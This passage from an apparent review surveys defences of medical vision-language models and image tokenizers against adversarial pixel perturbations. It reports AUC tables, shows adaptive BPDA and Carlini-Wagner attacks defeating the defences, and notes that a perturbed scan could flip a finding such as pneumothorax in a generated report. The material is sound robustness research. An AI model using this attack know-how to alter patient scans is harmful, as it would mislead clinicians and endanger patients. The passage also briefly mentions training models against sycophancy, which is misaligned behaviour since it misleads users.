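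*SafeMed-R1* is also unclear about what the researchers perturbed during training. The main text describes changes to the image, but the appendix describes changes of up to 0.01 to the "input embeddings". If the appendix is right, the model learned to resist small changes to the embeddings, and an attacker who edits pixels may be able to cause larger ones. The paper reports no certified accuracy for its randomised smoothing.

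The researchers suggest that written reasoning makes the model more robust, because the version that wrote out its reasoning scored about two points higher under attack. But that version also had an extra stage of adversarial training, which could explain the difference. With ordinary training, the version with written reasoning did slightly worse under attack.

The accuracy figures count only final answers, but a model can choose the right answer and still give false reasons for it. The appendix lists ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a text-only model, as the judge of the reasoning, so the judge couldn't compare the reasoning with the image.

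### Defences against other kinds of "adversarial" input

In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied noise in training data rather than an attack on a finished model. They altered between 5% and 30% of the image-caption pairs in a radiology dataset, using PGD to perturb the images in some versions and a language model to change up to five words in each caption in others. They then trained CLIP models on the altered data.

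Han and colleagues' defence, RAN, adds a small network that transforms the features from the damaged encoder. The extra training makes the features less redundant and separates the disease categories more clearly, while keeping the features close to the originals. They tested RAN on chest X-ray classification and on medical questions with a fixed list of possible answers.

RAN raised the score on chest X-rays from 80.2 to 81.8 when 20% of the training images contained perturbations, and from 81.2 to 82.5 when the training data was clean. On medical questions, the gains were 1.2 points with noisy data and 1.0 with clean data. Because the gains were nearly as large with clean data, RAN seems mostly to improve fine-tuning in general. These tests don't show whether it would protect a model from someone who alters a patient's scan.

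*Aloe-Vision* (2026) uses "adversarial" in another sense. It trained medical VLMs to resist misleading cues and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. What the models learned from one set of bone X-rays carried over to other specialties and image types. However, a model that ignores a misleading suggestion may still misread an image whose pixels an attacker has changed.

### Six defences for medical tokenizers

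In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences:

- Pixel noise adds random noise to the image before the tokenizer receives it.
- Smoothing adds noise just before quantization, repeats the quantization several times and keeps the most common codes.
- Encoder fine-tuning trains the encoder to give clean and perturbed images the same codes.
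- Decoder fine-tuning trains the decoder to produce a realistic and accurate picture even from an attacked image's codes.
- Two combinations pair encoder fine-tuning with either smoothing or decoder fine-tuning.

The table shows AUC under the label-free attack at 8/255 on the −1 to 1 scale (about 4 grey steps). "Pictures" means the classifier that reads reconstructed images, and "codes" means the linear classifier that reads the codes directly. The results are averages over chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, with 128 test images of each type.

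| Tokenizer and use | Unaltered | No defence | Pixel noise | Smoothing | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok, pictures | 0.947 | 0.697 | 0.889 | 0.719 | 0.720 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| MedITok, codes | 0.913 | 0.104 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.125 |
| UniTok, pictures | 0.937 | 0.856 | 0.902 | 0.843 | 0.847 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| UniTok, codes | 0.903 | 0.409 | 0.835 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.409 | 0.653 |
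| LlamaGen VQ-16, pictures | 0.942 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.661 | 0.740 | 0.896 | 0.890 |
| LlamaGen VQ-16, codes | 0.871 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.756 | 0.728 | 0.756 |
| FSQ, pictures | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.756 | 0.881 | 0.840 |
| FSQ, codes | 0.786 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.596 | 0.630 |

Fine-tuning the decoder can't help anything that reads the codes directly, such as LLaVA-Med, which uses MedITok's codes rather than reconstructed images. The codes are already wrong before they reach the decoder. On FSQ, the retrained decoder produced a higher AUC on attacked images than the original decoder did on unaltered ones (0.881 against 0.831), so some of the improvement may come from adapting a general-purpose decoder to medical images.

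Fine-tuning the encoder targets the right component, but it barely helped MedITok. Loughzali and colleagues trained each encoder on only 128 images per dataset and reused perturbations computed earlier, whereas full adversarial training computes new ones as the encoder changes. Their encoder may therefore have learned to resist the old perturbations but remained vulnerable to new ones.

Smoothing had almost no effect on the AUC from the codes, probably because the attack pushes embeddings well past the boundary. In the earlier number-line example, the attack moved an embedding from 3.4 to 9.4. If smoothing adds noise of 0.05, every repetition still gives code 9, so the vote returns the wrong code. Adding smoothing to encoder fine-tuning changed the AUC from the codes by less than 0.013. Under the supervised attack, the AUC on reconstructed images was zero for all four tokenizers even with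 smoothing.

Smoothing is also the only one of the six defences with a formal guarantee. On chest X-rays and retinal photographs, at least 98% of the answers with FSQ were certified as stable, but accuracy was exactly 50%.

Pixel noise, which involves no retraining, was the only defence that substantially helped both uses of MedITok. It also worked well on UniTok but did almost nothing for LlamaGen VQ-16 or FSQ. Loughzali and colleagues report no results against an attacker who adapts to the noise, so the recovery to 0.828 may depend on the attacker not expecting it. Malik and colleagues found that noise helped an ordinary LLaVA model, even when the attacker averaged over many noise patterns, but they state that it doesn't protect against an adaptive attacker with full access.

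The researchers also tested the fine-tuned encoders and decoders against adaptive attacks. One attack, which used BPDA to send gradients through the quantizer, reduced the AUC on reconstructed images from between 0.858 and 0.996 to about zero for MedITok, UniTok and LlamaGen VQ-16. The starting figures must come from milder conditions than those in the table, where some values are lower. FSQ's AUC under this attack ranged from 0.014 to 0.781 on retinal and skin images. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent protection came from gradient masking.

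Encoder fine-tuning also failed when the attacker changed the objective. Its average AUC was between 0.800 and 0.915 against the type of attack used in training, but fell to about zero against a Carlini-Wagner attack on the three tokenizers with learned codebooks. The Carlini-Wagner attack limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

No defence repaired every failure. A new decoder leaves the codes wrong, an encoder trained against one objective remains vulnerable to others, and noise helps only some tokenizers. Fine-tuning both the encoder and the decoder gave MedITok an AUC of 0.870 on pictures, about the same as fine-tuning the decoder alone, but left the AUC from the codes at 0.125.

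### No tests on written reports

No published study appears to have tested a retraining defence on medical report generation. Loughzali and colleagues didn't test any of their defences on LLaVA-Med, and *SafeMed-R1* evaluated only answers to questions.

Reports are harder to protect than single answers because they contain many statements. Suppose a report covers 14 findings and the model gets each one right 84.5% of the time under attack, which is SafeMed-R1's accuracy when answering questions. If the errors were independent, about 9% of reports would be completely correct, compared with about 29% at the model's accuracy on unaltered images. Real errors aren't independent, and describing a finding is a different task from choosing an answer, so these percentages are only an illustration.

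The standard training loss may also be poorly suited to reports, because it adds up the loss over every token. The inner search can raise this total by making routine phrases less likely, without changing a diagnosis. The model would then learn to keep its usual wording under attack, but an attacker could still easily add or remove the "no" before "pneumothorax". A developer could prevent this by directing the inner search at individual findings. They could then check the retrained model on scans with faint disease, where adversarial training is most likely to reduce accuracy.
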